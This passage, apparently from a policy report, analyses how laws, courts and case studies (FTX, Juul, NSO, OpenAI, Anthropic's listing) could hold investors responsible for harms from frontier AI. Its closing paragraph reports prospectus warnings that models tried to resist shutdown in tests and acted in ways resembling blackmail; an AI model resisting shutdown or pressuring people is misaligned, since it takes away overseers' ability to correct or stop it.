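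Ownership therefore affects which developers count as large. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 million, and a company with revenue of $2 billion buys 60% of it. The developer becomes large and has to publish the plan, but its new owner has no duties. A venture fund with 23% of the shares would not normally count as an affiliate.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also defines a frontier developer as whoever trained the model, according to the law firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Amendments in 2026 added the same $500 million threshold, again counting affiliates, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. New York goes slightly further than California on ownership. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, and those that are privately or closely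 held must include information about their owners, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. The law firm Davis Polk says an office within that department will administer the act, while the state attorney general can enforce some of its duties. The department will learn who owns the largest private developers, but the act gives it no power to ask those owners what they have done about safety.

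The "Loss of equity" section of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, like a similar provision in California, concerns how to measure a catastrophe, although its heading might seem to threaten shareholders. Damage to property of more than $1 billion can count as a catastrophe, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property.

California came closer to holding owners liable in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Under the bill, courts could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability, and if that arrangement would have stopped victims or the state from collecting. For example, a developer could not have avoided paying victims by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no assets. The bill still would not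 have affected most venture funds. Its successor, SB 53, which the California State Assembly's analysis calls "much narrower than its predecessor", omits the provision on affiliated companies.

### Four ways a court can reach an investor

A person injured by an AI system can still sue under general law. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) expect the ordinary duty of reasonable care to apply mainly to frontier developers, and perhaps to users, cloud providers, chip manufacturers and others who help bring a model to the public, but they do not mention investors. Petrin writes in *Corporate Accountability for AI* that courts have so far treated harm from AI as the responsibility of the companies that develop and deploy it. To recover damages from an investor, a claimant therefore has to show that the investor did more than invest. American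 law offers four main ways to do so.

A claimant can ask a court to pierce the corporate veil. Delaware courts consider whether the company had enough money for its business, kept its own accounts and held proper meetings, and whether the owner drained its funds or used it as a front. They also require fraud or injustice in how the owner used the company, and an unpaid victim is not enough. A typical start-up has its own bank account, a working board and real money from several investors, so a passive stake, a veto or a board seat would not expose its investors to this liability. In most states, having too little money to pay for an accident is not enough by itself to pierce the veil, so courts usually treat the judgment-proof companies that worry economists as ordinary companies that ran out of money.

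An investor is also liable if it takes a direct part in the wrong. In 2007 the Illinois Supreme Court heard a case in which the families of two workers killed in a refinery fire blamed budget cuts ordered by the parent company. The court held that a parent can be liable if it specifically directs how a subsidiary carries out a strategy the parent has imposed, goes beyond the normal control of an owner, and disregards the subsidiary's interests when injury is foreseeable. It also held that setting a tight budget is not enough on its own to make a parent liable.

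Suppose a venture partner on a start-up's board reads a report showing that the company's chatbot encourages self-harm, then tells the engineers to release it anyway. The partner could be personally liable. The fund might be too, but the claimant would have to overcome the usual presumption that a director doing board work acts for the company rather than for the fund. An investor that only voted for the annual budget would be fairly safe. A veto right affects liability only if the investor uses it, for example to block funding for a repair that it knows the product needs.

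Investors can also become liable by trying to help. Someone who takes on a safety task for another person and does it carelessly can be liable to third parties if the carelessness increases their risk or if people relied on the task being done properly. A fund would face some liability if it sent its own engineer to test every release, but much less if it made the company hire an outside laboratory.

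A third route is aiding and abetting. The usual test is whether the investor knew that the company was breaching a duty and substantially helped or encouraged the breach. Money can count as substantial help, but knowledge is hard to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which concerned a terrorism statute with a similar test, the US Supreme Court looked for conscious and culpable participation in the wrong and held that running a platform open to everybody was not enough. An investor that bought its shares in January could not have known about a breach that began in June. A claimant would have a stronger argument if the investor learned of the breach in July and paid the second half of its investment in August. Even then, some courts doubt that anyone can aid and abet negligence.

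The last route, control-person liability, comes from securities law. Anyone who controls a company that breaks the securities laws can be liable alongside it, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Control means the power to direct the company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or something else. Suppose a start-up tells buyers of its shares that its chatbot has passed a safety test that never took place, and they lose $30 million when the truth comes out. A lead investor that in practice ran the company could owe them the whole sum. A passive stake would not show control, and a veto or a single board seat rarely would, but courts consider all the evidence together. Courts disagree about whether the claimant must also prove that the controller took part in the deception. Only people who traded the shares can claim damages this way, so a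 teenager hurt by the chatbot could not.

| Route | Passive stake | Veto right | Board seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piercing the corporate veil | No | No | No |
| Direct participation | No | Only if the investor uses it to bring about the harm | Only if the director personally takes part |
| Aiding and abetting | No | Only with knowledge of the wrong and substantial help | Only with knowledge of the wrong and substantial help |
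| Control-person liability | No | Rarely alone, but it counts towards control | Rarely alone, but it counts towards control |

Directors also have a duty to the company to pay some attention to safety. Petrin argues that a successful lawsuit over AI harm can be a warning sign that requires the board to look more closely. But an investor can avoid nearly all of the exposure in the table by staying off the board and knowing little.

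Ramakrishnan identifies a similar problem with developers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warning that the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for their liability, but proposes regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts making sure that developers investigate. That reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to investors, who can remain ignorant of the risks more easily than the people who built the model.

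### The American rules on investment in Chinese AI

Since January 2025, the *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024) has required American investors to check Chinese AI companies before investing in them. The rule covers AI, semiconductors and quantum technology in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. It forbids Americans to make some investments and requires them to report others within 30 days of completion. Its treatment of an AI investment depends on how much computing power the Chinese company used to train its model and on what the model is for. In October 2026, the Treasury proposed a much simpler and stricter version.

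| What the Chinese company develops | Rule since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Ban | Ban |
| A model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mostly on biological sequence data | Ban | Ban |
| AI intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Ban | Ban |
| Any other model trained with more than 10²³ operations | Report | Ban |
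| Any other AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | Report | Ban |
| A smaller model for none of these uses | No duty | Ban |

The rule applies only to investors who know the relevant facts, but knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that a fact is true, or having reason to know it. If a fund did not make "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", for example into how large a company's model is, the department can treat it as having had reason to know.

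To judge whether an inquiry was good enough, officials consider:

- what the investor asked the company;
- which contractual promises it obtained or tried to obtain;
- how hard it looked for private and public information, including in commercial databases;
- whether it deliberately avoided finding out;
- whether it ignored warning signs, such as evasive answers.

An investor that has to report a deal must keep the supporting documents for ten years, including pitch decks, side letters and due diligence papers. If it discovers after the deal that the rule covered it, the investor has 30 days to tell the department. The investor has no general duty to monitor the company. If the company later trains a larger model, the investor can lawfully keep its existing shares but may not be able to buy more.

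Suppose an American fund puts $20 million into a Chinese company that has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The maximum civil fine is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, so the fund could owe $40 million. The department could also force it to sell the shares. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Under the old double liability rule, bank shareholders owed half as much in proportion to their stake, and only if the bank failed. Here the fund owes the fine even if the model never hurts anyone. That matters most for catastrophic risks, because the damage from a catastrophe, unlike a $40 million fine, would be more than anyone could pay.

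The rule also applies to Americans who help run or invest in foreign funds. An American board member of a foreign fund may not approve an investment that would be illegal for an American, but can avoid liability by staying out of the negotiations, the paperwork and the vote. An American limited partner in a foreign fund can be covered if it knows that the fund will probably invest in Chinese AI. It is exempt if it has committed no more than $2 million, or if it has a binding promise that the fund will not use its money for such deals. The second exemption gives pension funds a legal reason to negotiate side letters limiting how their money is used, though few have asked for similar letters on AI safety.

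Treasury had received only about 100 reports in roughly 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the text of the new proposal. The reports covered both semiconductors and AI, and some came from venture firms. The number may be small because Americans stopped investing in Chinese AI, chose companies below the thresholds, or failed to report. The department says it has been monitoring unreported and possibly illegal deals. The rule clearly gave investors a reason to check, but so far there is no good measure of how it changed what they checked.

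The proposal would implement the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which Congress passed in December 2025. The Act added hypersonic systems and supercomputing to the covered sectors, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the covered countries. The new rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). It would keep both the knowledge standard and the expectation of a diligent inquiry (US Treasury, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs*, 2026). The Act also keeps civil fines at the same level and retains the power to force a sale (*50 U.S.C. § 4587*). Comments close on 7 December 2026.

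Treasury's proposed rule calls every AI system a "super intelligence system", after President Trump's preferred name for AI. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that investing in a company that develops any such system would be illegal. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the proposal abandons the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for one number to separate advanced models from the rest. The definition would include anything that runs on a model, from software agents to self-driving cars. Rhodium also thinks the proposal is meant to close a gap that appeared when Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an American firm's investment in Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. The final rule is due by 13 March 2027.

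The rule aims to keep American money and expertise from helping a rival's military, and it does not protect people whom American AI might harm. A fund that may not invest in a Chinese company with a model trained on 10²⁵ operations can back a Californian company that used ten times as much compute, without asking about the model. But the rule shows that venture investors can be expected to find out basic facts about a model, since they already have to ask about Chinese companies' training compute and face a fine if they do not.

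The thresholds, which are based on computing power, are harder to copy. Computing power is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to danger when developers keep getting more capability from each operation. Treasury can avoid this problem by banning all investment in Chinese AI, since it does not want Americans to fund it. A government that wants its own AI industry to grow would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to require a check.

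### A duty to report what an investor knows

Massachusetts already penalised anyone who billed the state for false claims. Under a law adopted in January 2025, it can also pursue an investor that knows about a company's violation and does not tell the government within 60 days of identifying it. This applies to anyone who holds more than 10% of the company, and the definition of an investment interest includes pooled investment funds. The law followed the collapse of Steward Health Care, a hospital chain that the private equity firm Cerberus had once owned.

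Suppose a venture fund owns 15% of a start-up whose AI prepares medical bills. In March the fund learns that the software has been billing the state for treatments that nobody received, at a cost of $4 million. If the fund has said nothing by the end of May, the state could sue it for three times the loss, or $12 million, plus a penalty for each violation. A whistleblower could also bring the case and receive part of the money. The fund could be liable even if it did not control the company or take part in the billing.

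The legislature was concerned with health care, but it placed the new provision in the state's general law on false claims, so the provision probably also applies to other businesses that bill the state. For AI companies, it still covers only fraud against the government, not other harms such as a chatbot hurting a teenager.

A legislature could use the same design for safety. An investor that learned of a serious danger in a company's AI would have a fixed time to tell a regulator, and would share the liability only if it did not. This would solve the confidentiality problem, because the law would permit the disclosure, and it would require little of honest investors. Its weakness is that the duty depends on what the investor knows, so a fund that never asks for test results would have little to report. It is not yet clear whether Massachusetts courts will treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge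 under the new provision. The inquiry that Treasury requires would be a sensible addition.

### Bans on financing cluster munitions

Some countries forbid investors to fund cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Bombs that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. More than a hundred countries have joined the 2008 treaty against these weapons, which also forbids helping anyone to make them. The treaty does not mention investment, and its members disagree about whether financing counts as help. At least eleven members, including Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Switzerland, have banned such financing in their national laws.

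Laws against investing in cluster munitions differ in how much an investor has to know to break them. In New Zealand it is a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to invest money knowing that it will be used to develop or produce the munitions. That wording could exclude an investor who buys ordinary shares in a large arms company without knowing how the company will use the money. Switzerland bans direct financing, and also bans buying a producer's shares or bonds to get around that ban. The Dutch rule covers investments in producers whatever the money is used for, but it lets a fund follow a share index if producers make up less than 5% of the index.

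These bans are easy to understand because the treaty defines the weapon, nobody in those countries may lawfully make it, and only a few companies elsewhere do. Most AI has lawful uses, so a general financing ban would make no sense. A narrower ban could work for the few uses that a country has already prohibited. The EU AI Act, for example, bans some kinds of social scoring and the building of facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. Companies that break these rules face heavy fines, but the people who finance them have no separate duty.

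### The EU's corporate due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires very large companies to find and deal with human rights and environmental harm in their own operations and in much of their supply chain. Governments disagreed about how to treat finance, and the final text doesn't require banks and other financial companies to check their customers, including the companies they lend to or invest in. A large bank therefore has to look into the firm that makes its computers, but not an AI start-up it finances. Investment funds, including venture funds, are exempt from the directive altogether.

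The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive originally required the European Commission to report by July 2026 on whether financial firms needed further duties. The EU dropped that requirement when it narrowed the directive in early 2026. The directive now applies only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, which have until July 2029 to comply. The revision also removed the EU-wide rule that let victims claim compensation, leaving the matter to national law, and capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover.

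The OECD guidelines ask investors to carry out due diligence that the directive does not require, so the guidelines remain voluntary for nearly all investors. The retreat also suggests that a general law on investor due diligence would be hard to pass in Europe, since financial firms won their exemption before the wider backlash against the directive began.

Governments can write rules specifically for venture firms. In 2023 California passed a law requiring venture firms with a connection to the state to report each year on the race, gender and other characteristics of the founders they fund. The state's financial regulator collects the reports, and founders choose whether to provide the information. A regulator could use much the same procedure to ask how many of a firm's AI companies had an outside safety test.

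### Bills before Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go much further than any American law on AI. They had not released the full text when Axios published *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The summary does not mention investors or funding.

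The bill could still affect investors. A company that tried to violate or get around the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and an individual would face up to 20 years in prison. If the authorities dissolved a developer worth $1.25 trillion, a shareholder with 0.9% could lose more than $11 billion. Federal criminal law also punishes anyone who knowingly helps another person commit a crime, so an investor that deliberately paid for a forbidden training run could be guilty even without a clause on funding. Someone who bought shares before the ban and did nothing more would probably not be guilty.

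Proving what an investor knew would be hard under the permanent ban, because even a developer may not be able to tell in advance whether a new model will exceed human abilities. It would be easier during the pause, when all advanced development would have to stop, because an investor that funded a large training run could not easily claim to have misunderstood.

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025 to stop Americans from advancing AI in China, and said one of its aims was to ban investment there. The COINS Act and Treasury's proposal have since superseded much of that. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would let people sue developers, and in some cases deployers, over defective AI systems. It does not list anyone else, such as investors, as a possible defendant.

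Senator Elizabeth Warren and others have introduced the Stop Wall Street Looting Act several times, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would make private equity firms jointly liable for the debts and legal judgments of companies they take over. It was a response to firms that loaded hospitals and shops with debt. It would not normally cover a venture fund that buys a minority stake.

No bill now before Congress appears to require investors in American AI companies to check for danger to the public, or to pay damages when a company cannot. The proposals that would do so come from academics such as LoPucki.

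The table below uses the six duties set out earlier, from publishing a policy (1) to refusing to fund (6).

| Law or proposal | Investor's duty on the scale | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None as an investor | Providing, distributing or using AI | European Commission and national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | None; a controlling owner's revenue can make a developer "large" | Training a frontier model | State attorney general |
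| New York's RAISE Act | None; large private developers must report their owners | Training a frontier model | Department of Financial Services and state attorney general |
| California's venture reporting law | A form of 1, on founders instead of AI | Running a venture firm with a connection to California | State financial regulator |
| Outbound investment rules | 2 and 6, with some reporting under 4; contract promises (3) help to show diligence | Investing in certain Chinese AI companies, with knowledge or reason to know | Treasury, and the Justice Department for crimes |
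| Massachusetts false claims law | 4, then 5 if the investor stays silent | Knowing of a false claim for 60 days | State attorney general and whistleblowers |
| Cluster munitions financing bans | 6 | Financing a producer, in some countries only knowingly | National prosecutors or financial regulators |
| EU due diligence directive | 2 for very large companies, but not for their investments; funds are exempt | Size of the company | National authorities |
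| Veil piercing, direct participation, and aiding and abetting | 5 | Abusing the company's legal form, taking part in the wrong, or knowingly helping | Injured people, through the courts |
| Control-person liability | 5, but only towards people who traded the securities | Controlling a company that breaks securities law | Those people and the SEC |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | None stated; criminal law could impose 6 | Knowingly paying for banned development | Federal prosecutors |

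## Cases in which investors' conduct was tested

Most legal grounds for holding an investor liable depend on what the investor knew and whether it took part in the wrongdoing. Courts have rarely applied those tests to venture firms after harm to the public, and the best-known lawsuits concern cryptocurrency and e-cigarettes. Outside court, the owners of a spyware company and the investors in two frontier AI developers have also had to decide how to use their influence.

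### FTX's venture backers

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, secretly passed customers' deposits to a trading firm he also owned, Alameda Research. The judge who sentenced him put customers' losses at $8 billion and shareholders' losses at $1.7 billion. Sequoia Capital had invested about $214 million in FTX, and Paradigm, another venture firm, $278 million.

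Paradigm's co-founder Matt Huang testified at Sam Bankman-Fried's trial that he had known FTX had no proper board and that Alameda traded on the exchange. Bankman-Fried assured him that Alameda got no special treatment, and resisted having investors as directors. Paradigm invested anyway, and Huang admitted that it had not looked deeply enough. Paradigm could have refused to pay until FTX had a working board, but more than sixty investors joined one of FTX's rounds in 2021, so FTX could easily have done without Paradigm's money.

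Sequoia also published an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried on its website about seven weeks before the collapse, and later took it down. In February 2023 customers sued Sequoia, Paradigm and Thoma Bravo, arguing that the firms had claimed to have vetted FTX and then vouched for it. The case joined many others before a federal judge in Miami. In May 2025 that judge dismissed most of the claims against celebrities who had advertised FTX, because the customers had not shown that the celebrities knew about the fraud. A claim that a venture firm aided the fraud faces the same difficulty. The firms can also point out that a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of conspiring to defraud FTX's shareholders as well as its customers.

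These firms had a strong financial reason to find the problem, which cost them their entire investment, but they missed it. Investors have less reason to look for a danger that would mainly harm other people. However, Bankman-Fried lied to these firms during a boom, so the case is weaker evidence about what investors would learn from an honest company that answered their questions.

### Uniswap's investors and the scam tokens

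Uniswap is software that lets people trade crypto tokens without anyone approving the tokens first. In 2022 traders who had lost money on fraudulent tokens sued its developer, Uniswap Labs, and three of the company's investors: Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Union Square Ventures. The traders mostly did not know who had issued the tokens, so they could not sue the fraudsters. They argued that the investors helped control Uniswap through their stakes in the company and through tokens that let them vote on changes to the software. The investors almost certainly knew that scams were common in crypto, but that does not mean they knew about these particular scams.

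Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the case in August 2023. She compared the lawsuit to blaming the developer of a self-driving car because someone used the car to rob a bank. The traders had no valid claim against Uniswap Labs under federal securities law, so they had none against the investors for controlling it. The judge therefore did not have to decide how much influence makes an investor a controller. In February 2025 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal claims but sent the state-law claims back to her.

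The investors won the federal part of the case because the company did. The same reasoning might protect the backers of a developer whose freely downloadable model helps a stranger commit fraud. It would give less protection to the backers of a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, because the product itself is dangerous.

### Juul's investor-directors

Juul launched its e-cigarette in 2015 with advertising that featured young models. The share of American high school students who vaped any brand rose from about 12% in 2017 to 21% in 2018. Thousands of users, families and school districts sued the company, its founders and three directors, Nicholas Pritzker, Riaz Valani and Hoyoung Huh. Pritzker and Valani were also major early investors.

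The plaintiffs alleged that these three directors took over running Juul for much of a year from late 2015 and continued to market to young people despite internal warnings. The directors disputed this. Judge William Orrick allowed claims against them to proceed because the plaintiffs had alleged personal involvement in the marketing, beyond board membership. No jury decided whether the allegations were true. In December 2022, Juul settled more than 5,000 cases under an agreement that also covered its directors.

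The tobacco company Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul in December 2018 and agreed to help it with shop displays and regulators. In 2023, Altria settled lawsuits over Juul for $235 million, less than 2% of what it had paid for the shares, which by then had lost nearly all their value. Altria therefore lost far more from the fall in the share price than from the lawsuits, although a shareholder that sold in 2018 would have avoided both losses.

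Judge Orrick's ruling in the Juul case distinguishes funding a company from taking part in its conduct more clearly than anything in the FTX or Uniswap cases. The main complaint did not name as defendants the funds that had only bought Juul shares.

### Lawsuits against investors in AI companies

Plaintiffs have begun to sue large companies with financial ties to AI developers. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, sued the developer, its two founders and Google. Google had agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire back the founders. The complaint did not name Andreessen Horowitz, which had led a $150 million investment in Character.AI.

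In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claims against Google continue, including one for aiding and abetting. The mother who sued had alleged that Google knew of the danger from its own earlier research on similar chatbots and supplied the cloud computing the chatbot's developer relied on. Google's role as a supplier mattered more to the claim than any money it had paid. The judge ruled only on whether the allegations were enough for the lawsuit to proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

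A lawsuit from December 2025 comes closer to testing the position of financial investors. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, claims that ChatGPT strengthened the son's delusions about her. It sued OpenAI, Sam Altman, Microsoft and twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. Microsoft is a major shareholder, but the estate accuses it specifically of approving a model's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. The estate would have to show that any investor it eventually named had similar knowledge and involvement. Plaintiffs often list unknown defendants as a precaution, so their inclusion does not indicate that the claim against them is strong.

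### Novalpina's promise at NSO Group

An owner with full control should find it easier to keep a safety promise than a venture fund with one board seat. In February 2019 Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm, backed a buyout of the Israeli company NSO Group at a valuation of about $1 billion and became its majority owner. NSO sells governments Pegasus, spyware that can read the messages on a phone and switch on its microphone. Researchers had already found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists, and Amnesty and other groups wrote to Novalpina about these cases.

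Novalpina responded publicly in May 2019, promising to bring NSO into line with the UN Guiding Principles within 90 days. In September NSO published a human rights policy, with a committee to review sales. NSO reported in 2021 that it had cut off several customers for misuse and lost more than $100 million in revenue as a result. If that figure is right, the new rules had some effect.

Novalpina's promise did not prevent further scandal at NSO. WhatsApp accused NSO of having attacked about 1,400 of its users in the spring of 2019, just as Novalpina was making the promise. In July 2021 a group of news organisations published an investigation based on a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. NSO disputed what the list meant. Novalpina's three founders had meanwhile fallen out, and that summer the fund's limited partners, which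 included Oregon's public pension fund, handed control to a consulting firm. The US government restricted American exports to NSO in November 2021. The fund's new managers later described its stake in NSO as worthless.

NSO said that it could not see whom its customers were spying on unless they handed over their records during an investigation. Novalpina therefore had authority over the company but little information about how customers used the product. It also had loans to repay out of sales to those customers, which gave it a reason not to ask often. A developer that runs its chatbot on its own servers can see much more of how it is used, so its owner would have less excuse for not knowing. The NSO case shows that control and a recognised standard are not enough without independent access to evidence, though one case cannot establish that owners' promises usually fail. Because Novalpina's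 founders quarrelled, it is impossible to know whether the firm would have improved NSO with more time.

### Investors and the return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's investors had almost no formal power in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had accepted terms warning them to think of their money almost as a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. When the board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid", Microsoft learned of it only minutes before the public.

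OpenAI's investors had other ways to apply pressure after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Some investors looked into suing the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned.

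Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) attributes the reversal to the employee revolt and "huge pressure from investors". The two causes are hard to separate. The employees might have revolted without encouragement, but Microsoft's offer made their threat believable, and the share sale gave many of them a personal reason to want Altman back.

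Microsoft would have had very little control under the legal tests, since it had no vote and the nonprofit board could appoint its own members. An investor with few formal powers can therefore still have great influence over a frontier developer if it supplies something the company needs every day. A fund whose only tie to the company was a 0.9% stake could not have made Microsoft's offer.

The investors used their influence to restore a chief executive. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and was not about safety, so the case does not show investors overriding a decision about dangerous AI. But they could have applied the same pressure if the dismissal had been about safety.

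OpenAI has since restructured. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business, though the committee's chair does not. Nobody yet knows whether the committee could resist the kind of combined pressure from staff and investors that defeated the board in 2023.

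### Jaan Tallinn's early investment in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He was already funding research on the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, so he knew far more about the danger than most investors. He has since explained in an online discussion that his policy is roughly to invest in AI companies and spend the profits on AI safety.

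Tallinn thinks Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps at a better price. In his view, they chose investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He accepts that pointing to sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. His giving depends on his wealth, and he expects his giving to matter most if AI advances quickly, when his AI shares should be worth most.

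A critic in the same discussion argued that Anthropic would have struggled more without Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who also invested in the first round. Anthropic might have lost much of its early backing if people worried about AI had refused to support another developer. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, declined a chance to invest. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or help with work he thought increased the danger, and he feared that owning shares would bias his judgment.

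FTX's later investment in Anthropic gives Tallinn's argument some support. About a year after the first round, FTX paid $500 million for non-voting shares. This was four times the size of the first round, so plenty of money was available. But Bankman-Fried moved in the same circles as Tallinn and Moskovitz, so his investment is weak evidence of what ordinary venture firms would have offered in 2021.

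Tallinn's case for investing rests mostly on what he does with the profits. In the discussion he does not describe using his stake to change how Anthropic trains or releases its models. A fund that distributes donated money, much of it his, increased its grants from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says about half of his giving does not appear in those figures. He has also found it hard to turn shares in private companies into cash, so the growth in grants cannot be attributed to Anthropic. He has considered the objections seriously and admits that it is often unclear whether such money does more good than harm. His account is one investor's judgment of a decision that made him richer, and there is no way to know what would have happened if he had not invested in 2021.

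### What buyers of Anthropic's shares received

Tallinn's shares should be easier to sell now that Anthropic is a public company. Anthropic (2026) says it completed its listing on 20 November after selling 1.127 billion shares, including some that belonged to existing shareholders, at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, and that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after costs.

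Buyers received very little power in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes on general matters | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public buyers and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | No |
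| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but it elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Even if every Class A shareholder voted to replace one of the three directors whom shareholders elect, the founders could outvote them by 50.1% to 49.9%. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters.

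The trust consists of people with no financial interest in Anthropic, whose job is to protect its public mission. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. Judging by Anthropic's market value and the size of the largest non-voting stakes, 10% would be more than a billion shares, about as many as the company sold to the public, and would have cost around $100 billion. Delaware law also lets smaller shareholders, with $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation, sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose, though such suits are hard to win against directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

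Earlier investors had more say. Before the listing, the preferred shareholders elected one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June, citing a Harvard paper, that a large enough majority of investors could also abolish the trust. The new structure makes it harder for shareholders to push Anthropic towards faster releases or, equally, slower ones.

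Some shareholders have influence through other contracts. Five of the seven private buyers already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Google's purchase reduced the amount still to come under that arrangement to $10 billion. Revenue targets could discourage Anthropic from delaying a profitable model, though Zinner points out that having these rights does not prove that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

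### Who can halt a release at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do about it. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks. For other releases, the trust's power is less direct. It elects a majority of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule giving the board the final word on a dangerous model.

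The founders have several ways to resist the trust. They elect the other three directors, and they helped choose the first trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' views on safety therefore matter more than those of the people who bought the shares.

Sharma suggests that a board should work out what a 90-day delay would cost before it approves a launch. Anthropic can afford such a delay. It has about $70.7 billion of contractual payments due in the year from the end of September, or roughly $17 billion in an average 90 days, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Even if a delay wiped out a whole quarter's revenue, the payments and lost revenue together would equal less than a third of the money from the share sale, not counting wages and other running costs.

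The effect on the share price could be much larger. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, or about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If a delay cut the price by 5%, shareholders would lose $88 billion on paper. The founders could ignore shareholders' complaints, but they and their staff own shares too.

### The risk warnings in the prospectus

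Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it attributes to people inside and outside the company. According to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026), Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its models have tried to resist being shut down in tests and have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

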